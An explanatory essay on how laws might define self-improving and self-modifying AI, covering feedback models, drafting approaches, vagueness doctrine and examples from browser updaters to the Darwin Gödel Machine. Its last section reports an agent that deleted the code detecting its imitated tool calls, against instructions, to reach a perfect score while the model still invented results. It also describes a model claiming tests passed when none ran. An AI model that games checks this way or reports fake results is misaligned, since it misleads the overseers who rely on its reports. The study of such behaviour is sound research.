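# Defining self-improving and self-modifying software in law

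## What a legal definition of self-improving software has to separate

Self-improving software is software whose own operation makes it, or its later versions, work better. Several bills and draft treaties would restrict, monitor or ban its most powerful form, AI systems that build better AI systems, and each needs a definition of what it covers. A plain description such as "AI improving AI" fits very different activities. An engineer might leave a tuning program running overnight to find the learning rate (the size of the steps in which a model adjusts itself during training) that gives the fewest errors. A laboratory's AI agents might write the code, run the experiments and prepare the training for the laboratory's next model. The drafters want to cover the second activity, while engineers have done the first for more than a decade without alarming anyone.

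A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers inside the network. Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the shifts depends on the learning rate, which is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person or program chooses before the run begins. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and developers wrap the model in a scaffold, ordinary code that gives a language model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can run a program, read the result and try again. A successor model is a new model, with its own weights, that a developer trains to replace or surpass an existing one. A laboratory's AI can therefore get much better without any running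 system altering itself.

### Modifying, improving, and improving recursively

Self-modifying software changes its own code, settings or stored parameters, whether or not the changes improve it. A browser that installs an update modifies itself, even if the update makes it slower. A self-improving AI system is one whose own actions raise its measured performance or that of its later versions. Recursive self-improvement also requires each gain to make the system better at producing the next.

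Software can have one of these properties without the others. Agents that train a successor may leave their own code and weights unchanged, so a ban on self-modification would not cover them, even though they are the most likely route to recursion. The updating browser modifies its own code but is an unlikely route to recursion. The overnight tuner improves the model it works on but is no better at tuning the next morning.

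*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test for recursion, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) grades the kinds of change that fall short of this. A chatbot that corrects its answer within one conversation and then forgets the correction has made a local improvement. An assistant that saves the lesson for later users has adapted persistently. Recursive development begins only when the system changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its future updates.

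### A simple model of feedback

How a self-improvement loop behaves depends mostly on r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's. Suppose the first gain is 10 points. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, which total a little over 19 after five rounds. The total never reaches 20, however many rounds follow, because it approaches the first gain divided by 1 − r. If r is 1.5, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 and 50.6, and the total is about 132 after five rounds and over 1,100 after ten. If r is exactly 1, every round adds 10 points.

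*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models such a "reproduction number" for AI research. It multiplies how much a better AI raises research productivity by the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. With invented figures of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the number is 0.75 and the gains fade. If the laboratory speeds up its code review so that 0.8 of the benefit survives, the number rises to 1.2 and the gains compound. A legal test of what a model can do would miss this change, because no model became more capable. Burtsev also shows that several laboratories, each below 1, can exceed 1 together when improvements spread among them. A law that examines one company at a time could miss this.

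In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion, "self-sustaining acceleration", which requires the growth rate to rise while human labour and computing power stay constant. The second series above fails this test if its points measure capability directly, because its growth settles at a steady 50 per cent a round. It passes if the points are on a logarithmic scale, as in Burtsev's measure. A statute that used acceleration as its test would therefore have to specify the scale on which capability is measured.

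Their rough calibration of September 2026 puts the loop below the threshold of 1. To reach the threshold, a one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per unit since coding agents appeared, and the figure is rising. Progress has since looked faster. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had advanced in a year by what would earlier have taken two. That does not settle whether the loop has crossed the threshold, because in Burtsev's model money and computing power can produce rapid progress below it, and a loop that has only just crossed it can look like ordinary growth.

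### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Researchers and companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that AI cannot yet do this. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, used the term more loosely in a newsletter the same month. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quoted definitions since 1965, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

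In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026) compared how people use the term. They found that everyone agrees it refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, or for a fully autonomous process. The researchers stopped using it as a technical term. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loosest definition would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, because people have always used tools to make better tools.

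Writers also disagree about what "self" means. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, used it in 2008 to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that AI automating AI research is something else. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls these the "hard" and "easy" versions and expresses doubt that neural networks can achieve the hard one. The history supports Lermen only in part. The mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument Yudkowsky extended, wrote about machines that design better machines, and said nothing there that requires a machine to edit itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, for a process that feeds into itself, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes people, agents, automated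 evaluators and computers in one improving system.

A legislator's choice of definition has immediate effects. By Anthropic's count, its engineers relied on its model Claude for more than 80 per cent of the code they merged in May 2026. OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that a human researcher works, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. So a ban on any feedback would stop the leading laboratories today, but a ban on Anthropic's version would affect nothing now in operation, and a company could avoid it indefinitely by keeping one person to choose research directions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a definition between these two, in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then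 uses the improved version to improve again. The institute reports no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

### The questions a definition can turn on

Six questions do most of the work of separating the tuner from the laboratory.

| Question | Overnight tuner | Laboratory's research agents |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | One setting of one training run | Scaffold, training code and a successor's weights |
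| Who chooses the change? | The tuner, within a range an engineer set | The agents, towards goals researchers set |
| Does a person approve it? | Often nobody looks until the run ends | People decide on release; AI reviews much of the code |
| Do gains feed back? | No, the tuner stays as it was | Yes, the next model joins the research |
| How large is the effect? | Usually a modest drop in errors | Possibly faster progress across the field |
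| What did the developer intend? | A better model for one task | A better model and a faster laboratory |

A clause about improvement "without human involvement" would exempt both of the following experiments unless it named the kind of involvement that counts. In the first, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. Salvaggio describes the second, a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents had less guidance. They received research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the human researchers behind those papers graded the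 results. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Much therefore depends on who sets the measure of success. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for specifying the degree and location of human involvement.

Human approval has the same weakness, because someone who signs off hundreds of changes a day approves them only as a formality. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now also reads proposed changes.

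An intent to improve the model does little to separate one case from another, because the engineer with the tuner and the head of a laboratory both want a better model. An intent test is useful only if it concerns whether the developer means the improved system to carry out the next round of improvement. Even then, it would miss a self-improvement loop that nobody planned.

### Five ways to draft the line

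Having answered those questions, a drafter has to choose a form of words, and there are five broad methods.

A conduct rule is based on an act, such as using an AI system to train its successor. Investigators can look for the act in logs and code, but the rule also covers a student who uses a chatbot to debug a small training script. A capability rule is based on what a system can do. It can apply before anyone does harm, but it depends on tests, and a new scaffold can give a model abilities it lacked when it was tested. A consequence rule is based on a result, such as a loss of human control. This is closest to what drafters fear, but the rule usually applies too late to prevent it, and a developer may have no way of knowing beforehand whether a project will break the rule.

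A legal definition can replace the word "self-improving" with a measurable quantity, such as the computing power spent on training, the share of research that AI carries out, or the speed-up over an earlier period. The EU's AI Act identifies the largest general-purpose models partly by training computation. A numerical threshold makes it clearer which systems the law covers, but companies can avoid the law by staying just below it.

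The remaining method is delegation, in which the legislature states a purpose and a regulator fills in the definition. This has become harder in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the decision, courts must still respect a power to define terms that Congress has validly granted to an agency, but the grant must be explicit. A handbook on legal definitions of AI from the policy organisation Aspen Digital therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer pass this job to agencies.

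The handbook also notes that companion terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system" often do more than the headline definition to settle who is covered. It adds that some laws work better with no definition of the technology, because they regulate the harm or the behaviour directly. That advice suits discrimination or fraud, where the harm exists with or without AI. It suits a runaway research loop less well, because the development process is itself what the law is meant to stop.

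### Why a criminal ban needs tighter words than a reporting duty

An overly broad criminal ban does more harm than an equally broad reporting duty. The duty produces extra paperwork, which the regulator can discard, but the ban exposes engineers to prosecution for tuning a model or scares them away from lawful work. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bill planned by US Representative Ro Khanna would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Had the ban contained only the phrase "self-improving AI", it might have covered the overnight tuner, depending on whether a court counted the model being trained as part of the tuner's "self".

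Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide for themselves. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered to show "credible and reliable" identification, because officers alone decided what satisfied it. A definition of self-improving software that relied on the phrase "meaningfully more capable" would invite a similar complaint. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that it tolerates looser wording where penalties are civil, and that requiring proof of knowledge or intent can help make a law less vague. American courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a loosely worded ban may reach less than its sponsors hoped. In Europe, Article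 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires the law to define an offence clearly.

Vagueness and overinclusiveness are separate faults in a definition. A ban on "any program that changes its own code" is clear but overinclusive, because it would outlaw a browser that updates itself, which its drafters did not intend. It is also underinclusive, because it misses agents that train a separate successor. A ban on "dangerous self-improvement" would not cover the browser, but it is so vague that a laboratory could learn almost nothing from it about where the offence begins. Fixing one fault often introduces the other, because precise words tend to describe techniques, and dangerous and harmless programs share most of their techniques.

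### Eight test programs

Eight programs cover most of the range that a definition has to sort:

- A self-updating program, such as a web browser, fetches a newer version from its maker and replaces itself with it.
- A self-compiling compiler translates source code into a runnable program, including the source code of its own next version.
- A hyperparameter tuner tries out settings for a training run and keeps the best.
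- An AutoML system automatically chooses a machine-learning model, its architecture or its hyperparameters.
- AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold from 2023, has a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out with tools.
- BabyAGI, a much shorter program from the same year, has a language model write, reorder and work through its own task list.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, rewrites its own scaffold, tests each variant and keeps an archive of the results.
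- A frontier laboratory's automated research loop uses the company's current models to do much of the work of building the next one.

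## Ordinary programs that rewrite, update or tune software

Engineers have used the first four test programs for years, and none of them needs a language model. A statute that covered them by accident would cover most of the software industry. Yet each fits some short phrase that a drafter might use to define self-improving AI, and the way each program works explains why that phrase is too broad.

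### A program that installs its own next version

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, publishes the design of an updater that keeps applications, including itself, up to date. The updater runs every hour. If at least five hours have passed since its last check, it sends a server details of the installed applications, and the server determines whether anything should change. When the updater itself is out of date, it downloads the newer version and unpacks it into a separate folder, so both versions are present for a while.

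Before the new version replaces the old one, it must pass a test in which it requests an update to a dummy application from the server, downloads it and applies it. Passing shows that the new version can still fetch updates, without which it could not repair itself. The new version then takes over the old one's connections to the operating system and becomes active. The next time the old version starts, it detects this and uninstalls itself.

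An automatic updater replaces all of a program's code, so the program is self-modifying by any reading. Engineers write each version and a server selects which computers receive it, but the person at the computer usually sees none of this. A clause about changes "without human approval" would therefore also depend on whose approval counts. Improvements feed back in one limited sense, since a repair to the download code makes the next update more likely to arrive. But the updater only delivers the next version and doesn't help create it.

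### A compiler that compiles itself

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an older compiler to build each new one, a process called bootstrapping. According to *What Bootstrapping does*, a guide for developers of the Rust programming language, the first Rust compiler was written in OCaml and abandoned long ago. A build now starts by downloading a recent test release of the compiler.

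Suppose that the developers have just added a new optimisation, a trick for producing faster instructions. The build then goes through these stages:

1. Stage 0 is the downloaded compiler, which lacks the trick.
2. Stage 0 translates the new source code into the stage 1 compiler. Stage 1 can apply the trick to other programs, but its own instructions came from the older compiler and are no faster.
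3. Stage 1 translates the same source code into stage 2, which both applies the trick and benefits from it. Rust's users receive this one.
4. Stage 2 can translate the source code yet again. The output should match stage 2 exactly, because stages 1 and 2 came from the same source code and follow the same rules.

GCC, a widely used free compiler, runs the last comparison by default, and according to its manual a mismatch is a sign of a potentially serious bug. So the compiler gains only once from compiling itself, and r is zero after the first round in the feedback model described earlier.

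A compiler can also speed itself up using measurements of its own work. In the process LLVM describes for its Clang compiler, developers build Clang normally, then use that copy to build a second Clang with counters that record which parts of the code run most. They run the second copy on typical jobs, and the recommended jobs include compiling Clang itself. They then build a third Clang, using the recorded profile to arrange its instructions for the most common paths. LLVM's users report that compile times can fall by 20 per cent. In experiments with a much older version of GCC, the reduction was about 7 per cent. The technique is routine, and Rust's *Optimized build pipeline* describes its use in building the Rust compiler for distribution.

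A second round would add little, because the third Clang does the same work as before and would produce almost the same profile. People also choose which jobs to profile, and a bad choice wastes the effort. For example, a detailed profile of Clang compiling for one kind of processor is little help to someone who compiles for another.

The compiler clearly meets a definition such as "software that uses data about its own operation to improve its performance". It also slightly speeds up its own development, because the people writing the next version spend less time waiting for builds. The loosest definitions of recursive self-improvement would count this as a loop, even though every new idea comes from people.

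### Code that changes while it runs

Unlike the self-compiling compiler, which writes a new program and leaves the running copy alone, some ordinary software changes its instructions while it runs. A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a running program, usually those that run most often, into machine instructions. Alden (2024) describes one that developers prepared for the Python language, which turns Python's intermediate instructions (bytecode) into machine code. It is still labelled experimental in the October 2026 release. On a standard set of benchmarks it makes programs 7 to 8 per cent faster on Linux machines with Intel-type processors and 11 to 12 per cent faster on Macs with ARM processors. Individual results range from about 15 per cent slower to more than twice as fast, so for some programs this is self-modification without improvement.

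Python rewrites instructions even without the just-in-time compiler, using a scheme set out in *PEP 659* (Shannon, 2021). An instruction that adds two values normally has to check first whether they are whole numbers, text or something else. Once it has run often enough on whole numbers, Python overwrites it with a version that handles them quickly. A counter tracks how often the values are still whole numbers, and if their type changes, Python puts a general version back. Shannon estimated a speed-up of 10 to 60 per cent.

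The Linux kernel document *Static Keys* describes how the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles features that are usually switched off. Checking each time whether a feature is on would slow the kernel slightly, so the kernel puts an instruction that does nothing where the check would go. When someone turns the feature on, the kernel overwrites that instruction with a jump to the feature's code.

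A ban on software that "alters its own code during operation" would cover every Android phone and most web servers, because they run on Linux. In all these cases engineers wrote the rules for the replacement code beforehand, and the running program only applies them.

### A tuner with twenty trials

A hyperparameter tuner works on another program, the model in training, without changing its own code. Optuna, a popular open-source tuner, uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. By default, it picks settings at random for the first ten trials, then sorts the finished trials into a good group and the rest. Optuna's source code defines the good group as the best tenth of the trials, rounded up, with a maximum of 25.

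For each group, the tuner estimates how densely the tried values cluster at each point x in the range. The estimate is l(x) for the good group and g(x) for the rest. The tuner then chooses the candidate with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), which is high where good results are common and poor ones are rare.

Suppose an engineer is training a network to sort photographs into ten categories and wants the best learning rate between 0.00001 and 1. The figures in this example are invented, but the size of the search is ordinary. T-Systems' *TPE Algorithm*, a cloud provider's manual page on one method for such searches, recommends 10 to 20 trials.

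| Trial | Learning rate | Errors | Trial | Learning rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 41% | 11 | 0.004 | 8.4% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 90% | 12 | 0.005 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 14% | 13 | 0.008 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 52% | 14 | 0.012 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 11% | 15 | 0.006 | 7.7% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 90% | 16 | 0.0045 | 8.2% |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 23% | 17 | 0.007 | 7.6% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 19% | 18 | 0.0055 | 7.9% |
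| 9 | 0.003 | 9.0% | 19 | 0.0065 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 34% | 20 | 0.009 | 8.0% |

The random trials are scattered across the range, and in two of them training fails and the network does no better than guessing. After trial 10 the good group contains only trial 9, so trial 11 tests a value close to it. From trial 12 the group has two members, because a tenth of eleven rounds up to two. Trials 11 and 12 both beat trial 9, so trial 9 drops into the other group and the next proposal rises to 0.008. Trial 14 overshoots, and the search then moves back. The best result, at trial 19, has 7.5 per cent errors, against 9 per cent for the best random trial.

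The engineer fixed almost everything else beforehand, including the range, the number of trials, the photographs, the network and the score. The tuner cannot try a learning rate of 2, and it could not detect the error if half the photographs had the wrong label. Within those limits, it chooses every value without human approval.

It is hard to say whether the gains feed back into the tuner. The trained network never becomes part of it, but the tuner's record of trials grows and changes what it proposes next. Read literally, the test for recursion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* arguably covers this. The tuner fails the stricter test in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, because its sorting rule and ratio are the same at trial 20 as at trial 11. By default, each new search also starts again with ten random trials.

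### AutoML and the search for new architectures

AutoML extends the same method from one setting to the whole choice of model. A bank might give an AutoML package a table of past loans and ask it to predict defaults. The package prepares the columns, tries several families of model, such as decision trees and neural networks, and tunes their settings. It scores each candidate on loans kept out of the training data, which guards against choosing a model that has merely memorised its examples. Many packages then combine the best candidates instead of choosing only one. AutoGluon, an open-source package from Amazon, relies heavily on this combining step and on settings that its developers worked out in advance, so it searches less on the user's machine.

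Neural architecture search, a branch of AutoML, looks for the best arrangement of a network's layers and connections. A person first defines the options. Suppose a network has ten layers, and each layer offers four heights, four widths and four numbers of filters (small windows that scan an image). Each layer then has 64 possible settings, and the network has 64¹⁰ possible designs, more than a billion billion. That is too many to train, so the software samples some and trains each one briefly, or lets many candidates share the weights of one large network.

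The best-known early example, and the hardest for a drafter, is a system that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le built at Google in 2016. It used one neural network, called a controller, to design others. The system trained each design for a short time, measured its accuracy on images not used in its training, and adjusted the controller's weights to make accurate designs more likely. It tried 12,800 designs, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. Within two years, other researchers had cut a comparable search to less than a day on one processor.

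The search yields a design, which engineers must then turn into a model. They usually train the winning design in full, often from fresh random weights and after another round of ordinary tuning, as Zoph and Le did. If the new model replaces an older one, it is a successor model.

Zoph and Le's system was an AI that designed AI and got better at it with practice, but the networks it produced classified images and could not design anything. Its controller improved only at choosing from a list that people had written, and the networks it designed did nothing to improve the controller.

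### What short phrases catch

Applied to the four programs, phrases of the kind that appear in news reports and early drafts give these results:

| Wording | Updater | Compiler | Tuner | AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Modifies its own code" | Caught | Unclear | Not caught | Not caught |
| "Improves its own performance" | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Improves an AI model" | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
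| "AI that designs AI" | Not caught | Not caught | Unclear | Caught |
| "Acts without approval of each change" | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The compiler's status in the first row is unclear because it writes a new copy of itself and someone else installs it. A court would have to decide whether "its own code" means the running copy or the product. The tuner's status in the fourth row is unclear because its statistical estimates may not count as AI and choosing one number may not count as design.

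Combining phrases excludes some ordinary programs but not all of them. For example, a definition that required an AI system, a new AI model and no approval of individual changes would exclude the updater and the compiler but still cover architecture search.

All four programs lack two things that the laboratory's research loop has, at least in part. They cannot choose their own goals or go beyond the methods that people gave them, and their gains do not make them much better at finding further gains. A larger search space does not remove the first limit, because even a billion billion designs do not include a better way of collecting data.

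Both differences are matters of degree. In 2020 Google researchers built AutoML-Zero, which assembled whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered the standard way of training a small neural network. Such a search could find a better training method, which engineers could then use on the next search program. An engineer can also set a tuner to tune its own settings, such as how many random trials it runs at the start. That tuner would be improving its ability to improve, although the gains would probably run out after a round or two.

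Exempting these tools by name, as "hyperparameter tuning" or "AutoML", would give a laboratory a reason to describe much of its automated research that way. It would also cover a tuner whether the laboratory ran it on a small photograph sorter or on its next frontier model. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only searches in which a person had fixed the options and the measure of success before the search began.

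## Agent frameworks from AutoGPT to the Darwin Gödel Machine

An exemption for searches in which a person has fixed the options and the measure of success would not cover agents that run on language models, because a language model can write any program and nobody can list its options beforehand. The other four test programs are all agents of this kind, and they differ mainly in what they produce or change. AutoGPT writes files for its user, BabyAGI rewrites a task list, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold, and a laboratory's research loop produces a new model.

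### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. The model behind it, OpenAI's GPT-4, could only produce text. AutoGPT turned the text into actions and sent the results back to the model, in a loop:

1. The user gives the agent a role and a few goals.
2. AutoGPT sends the model the goals, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened so far.
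3. The model replies with its reasoning, a plan and one command, such as searching the web, reading a file or running a Python script.
4. AutoGPT shows the command to the user, who can authorise it, authorise a batch of commands, reply with feedback or quit.
5. AutoGPT carries out the command, adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

Suppose a user asks AutoGPT to compare the prices of ten bicycle helmets. The model searches for reviews, then opens a few shops' pages and saves the prices to a file. It writes a script to sort them, but the script crashes because one price contains a currency symbol. AutoGPT adds the error message to the record, and the model replies with a corrected script, which works. AutoGPT has improved the script without changing its own code.

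Richards announced code execution in a post on 1 April 2023, saying that AutoGPT could now "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The post had over four million views, according to Brevis Research. By default, however, AutoGPT's file commands work inside a workspace folder, away from the program's own files, and it cannot reach GPT-4's weights, which are on OpenAI's servers. If a user switches on shell commands, the model has much wider control of the computer, and AutoGPT could then overwrite its own source code. Whether AutoGPT can modify itself therefore depends partly on a setting.

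AutoGPT's memory also depends on a setting. According to the instructions in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, most of the memory options wipe everything when the program starts, so lessons from one run are lost before the next. A user who chooses the Redis database and turns off the wipe keeps them. Under the grading in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, that choice moves AutoGPT from local improvement to persistent adaptation, with no change to its code.

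A clause about human approval would run into the same difficulty. In AutoGPT's normal mode, a person authorises each command or types a number to authorise that many in a row. In "continuous mode", which the user turns on with one extra word on the command line, the program runs without authorisation. The instructions warn users that it may run forever or do things they would not have allowed. A law that applied to agents acting "without human approval" would cover some people's use of AutoGPT and not others', and a drafter would have to decide whether the duty falls on Richards, who wrote the mode, or on the person who switched it on.

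### BabyAGI and its task list

Yohei Nakajima, an investor and not a professional software developer, wrote BabyAGI in the same month. He had seen people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company (Fortune, 2023). He realised only later that he had built something more general, an agent that works through tasks.

The program keeps a list of tasks and a database of results, and it makes three kinds of call to a language model. The execution call takes the first task and relevant earlier results, and returns an answer. The creation call takes that answer and the overall objective, and returns new tasks. The prioritisation call reorders the whole list and, according to KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023), returns it as a numbered list. The cycle repeats until someone stops it.

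If the objective is to open a bakery, the first task might be to draw up a plan. The resulting plan mentions premises, permits and suppliers, so the creation call adds a task for each, and the prioritisation call moves permits to the top because a refusal would end the project. The next execution call writes a few paragraphs about permits but cannot apply for one, because the 2023 program had no tools. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which shows programmers how to rebuild it, says that BabyAGI can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

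BabyAGI's task list may improve as results accumulate, but the cycle doesn't change its code, its prompts or the model's weights. Still, the LangChain guide offers to help readers build "recursive agents". Programmers use "recursive" for any procedure that works on its own output, and BabyAGI fits that sense. If a statute banned recursive systems without defining the word, someone could argue that the ban covers BabyAGI.

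Nakajima has since archived this program, and *BabyAGI* now refers to a quite different one, a framework for an agent that builds itself. The framework stores functions (small named pieces of code) in a database. When a user makes a request, such as fetching a sports score and emailing it, the agent first checks whether a stored function will do. If none will, it breaks the job into smaller reusable parts, writes a function for each, combines them and stores them all. In another mode, the agent takes a description of a person, such as a salesperson at a software company, invents tasks that this person might ask for and writes functions for them in advance.

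This version modifies its own code in the sense that its library grows, and later requests can use functions that the agent wrote for earlier ones. The function that writes new functions is itself stored, and the framework has a command for updating stored functions, so the agent could also change its own machinery. Nakajima warns that the generated code is minimal and that the self-building features may not work as intended. The agent also mostly gains new abilities rather than getting better at writing functions. For example, a function for sending email lets it do more but does not make it much better at writing the next function. An inspector who tested "BabyAGI" against a legal definition would reach different answers for the two programs, and the test program here is the 2023 task list.

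### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Almost no real change can be proved to be an improvement in this way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test, in which the system changes its code and scores the new version on programming problems.

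The process starts with one simple coding agent. It consists of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool is crude, and can only show a whole file or overwrite a whole file. From there, each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The program chooses a parent from an archive of the agents made so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
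3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The copy becomes a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the program discards it.
5. A child that passes goes on to 50 more tasks, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising go on to another 140. The child then joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

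The choice of parent favours agents that score well and that have few children so far. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, almost the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks (0.047). The search therefore keeps returning to weak, childless agents in case their descendants perform better. In the lineage of the best agent on one benchmark, scores fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 before recovering.

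The agents can rewrite only their own scaffold. The language models' weights stay fixed, as do the researchers' rules for choosing parents and admitting children, the benchmark, and the instructions to o1. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, with a time limit on each run. The researchers monitored the changes, but no one approved them individually.

The changes that survived were the sort a human engineer might make. One agent gained a tool for replacing a specific piece of text in a file instead of the whole file. Others gained the ability to view a range of lines, to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best, or to take earlier failed attempts into account.

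### Scores, controls and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems reported in Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search.

The Polyglot gain is smaller on the full benchmark, where the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of tasks and the starting agent solved 14.2 per cent. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score is partly luck. The fairer estimate of the gain is therefore about 16 points, not 24. Three repeated runs on the smaller set averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the improvement was not just luck.

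To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

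The third row matters most for a legal definition. In that control, the agents being modified improved, but the agent modifying them stayed the same. It still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. So roughly 60 per cent of the improvement came from an ordinary search with a fixed searcher, and at most about 40 per cent came from the searcher getting better. The archive mattered more than self-improvement, since the gains almost vanished without it.

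Even the 40 per cent figure needs some caution, because the comparison does not hold spending constant. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, while the runs with a fixed modifier and without an archive each cost about $10,000. The researchers also report the spread across repeated runs only for Polyglot, where testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

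The improved scaffolds also worked with models other than the one used in the search, though unevenly. The search on SWE-bench used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of 200 tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23 to 33 per cent. The scaffold from the Polyglot search transferred much less well. On Polyglot, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

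Transfer between benchmarks was similarly lopsided. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of general skill. The results support that interpretation for the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent looks more like a scaffold fitted to one model and one kind of exercise. The researchers also observe that stronger models now need less scaffolding on such benchmarks, so a similar search today would probably find less to improve.

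### An agent that gamed its score

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's command and results as plain text without using the tool. For example, it might write that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold attach special markers to every real use of a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. They scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0, and ran 150 iterations. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, partly by removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The detector then found no imitated calls,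 but the model was still inventing results.

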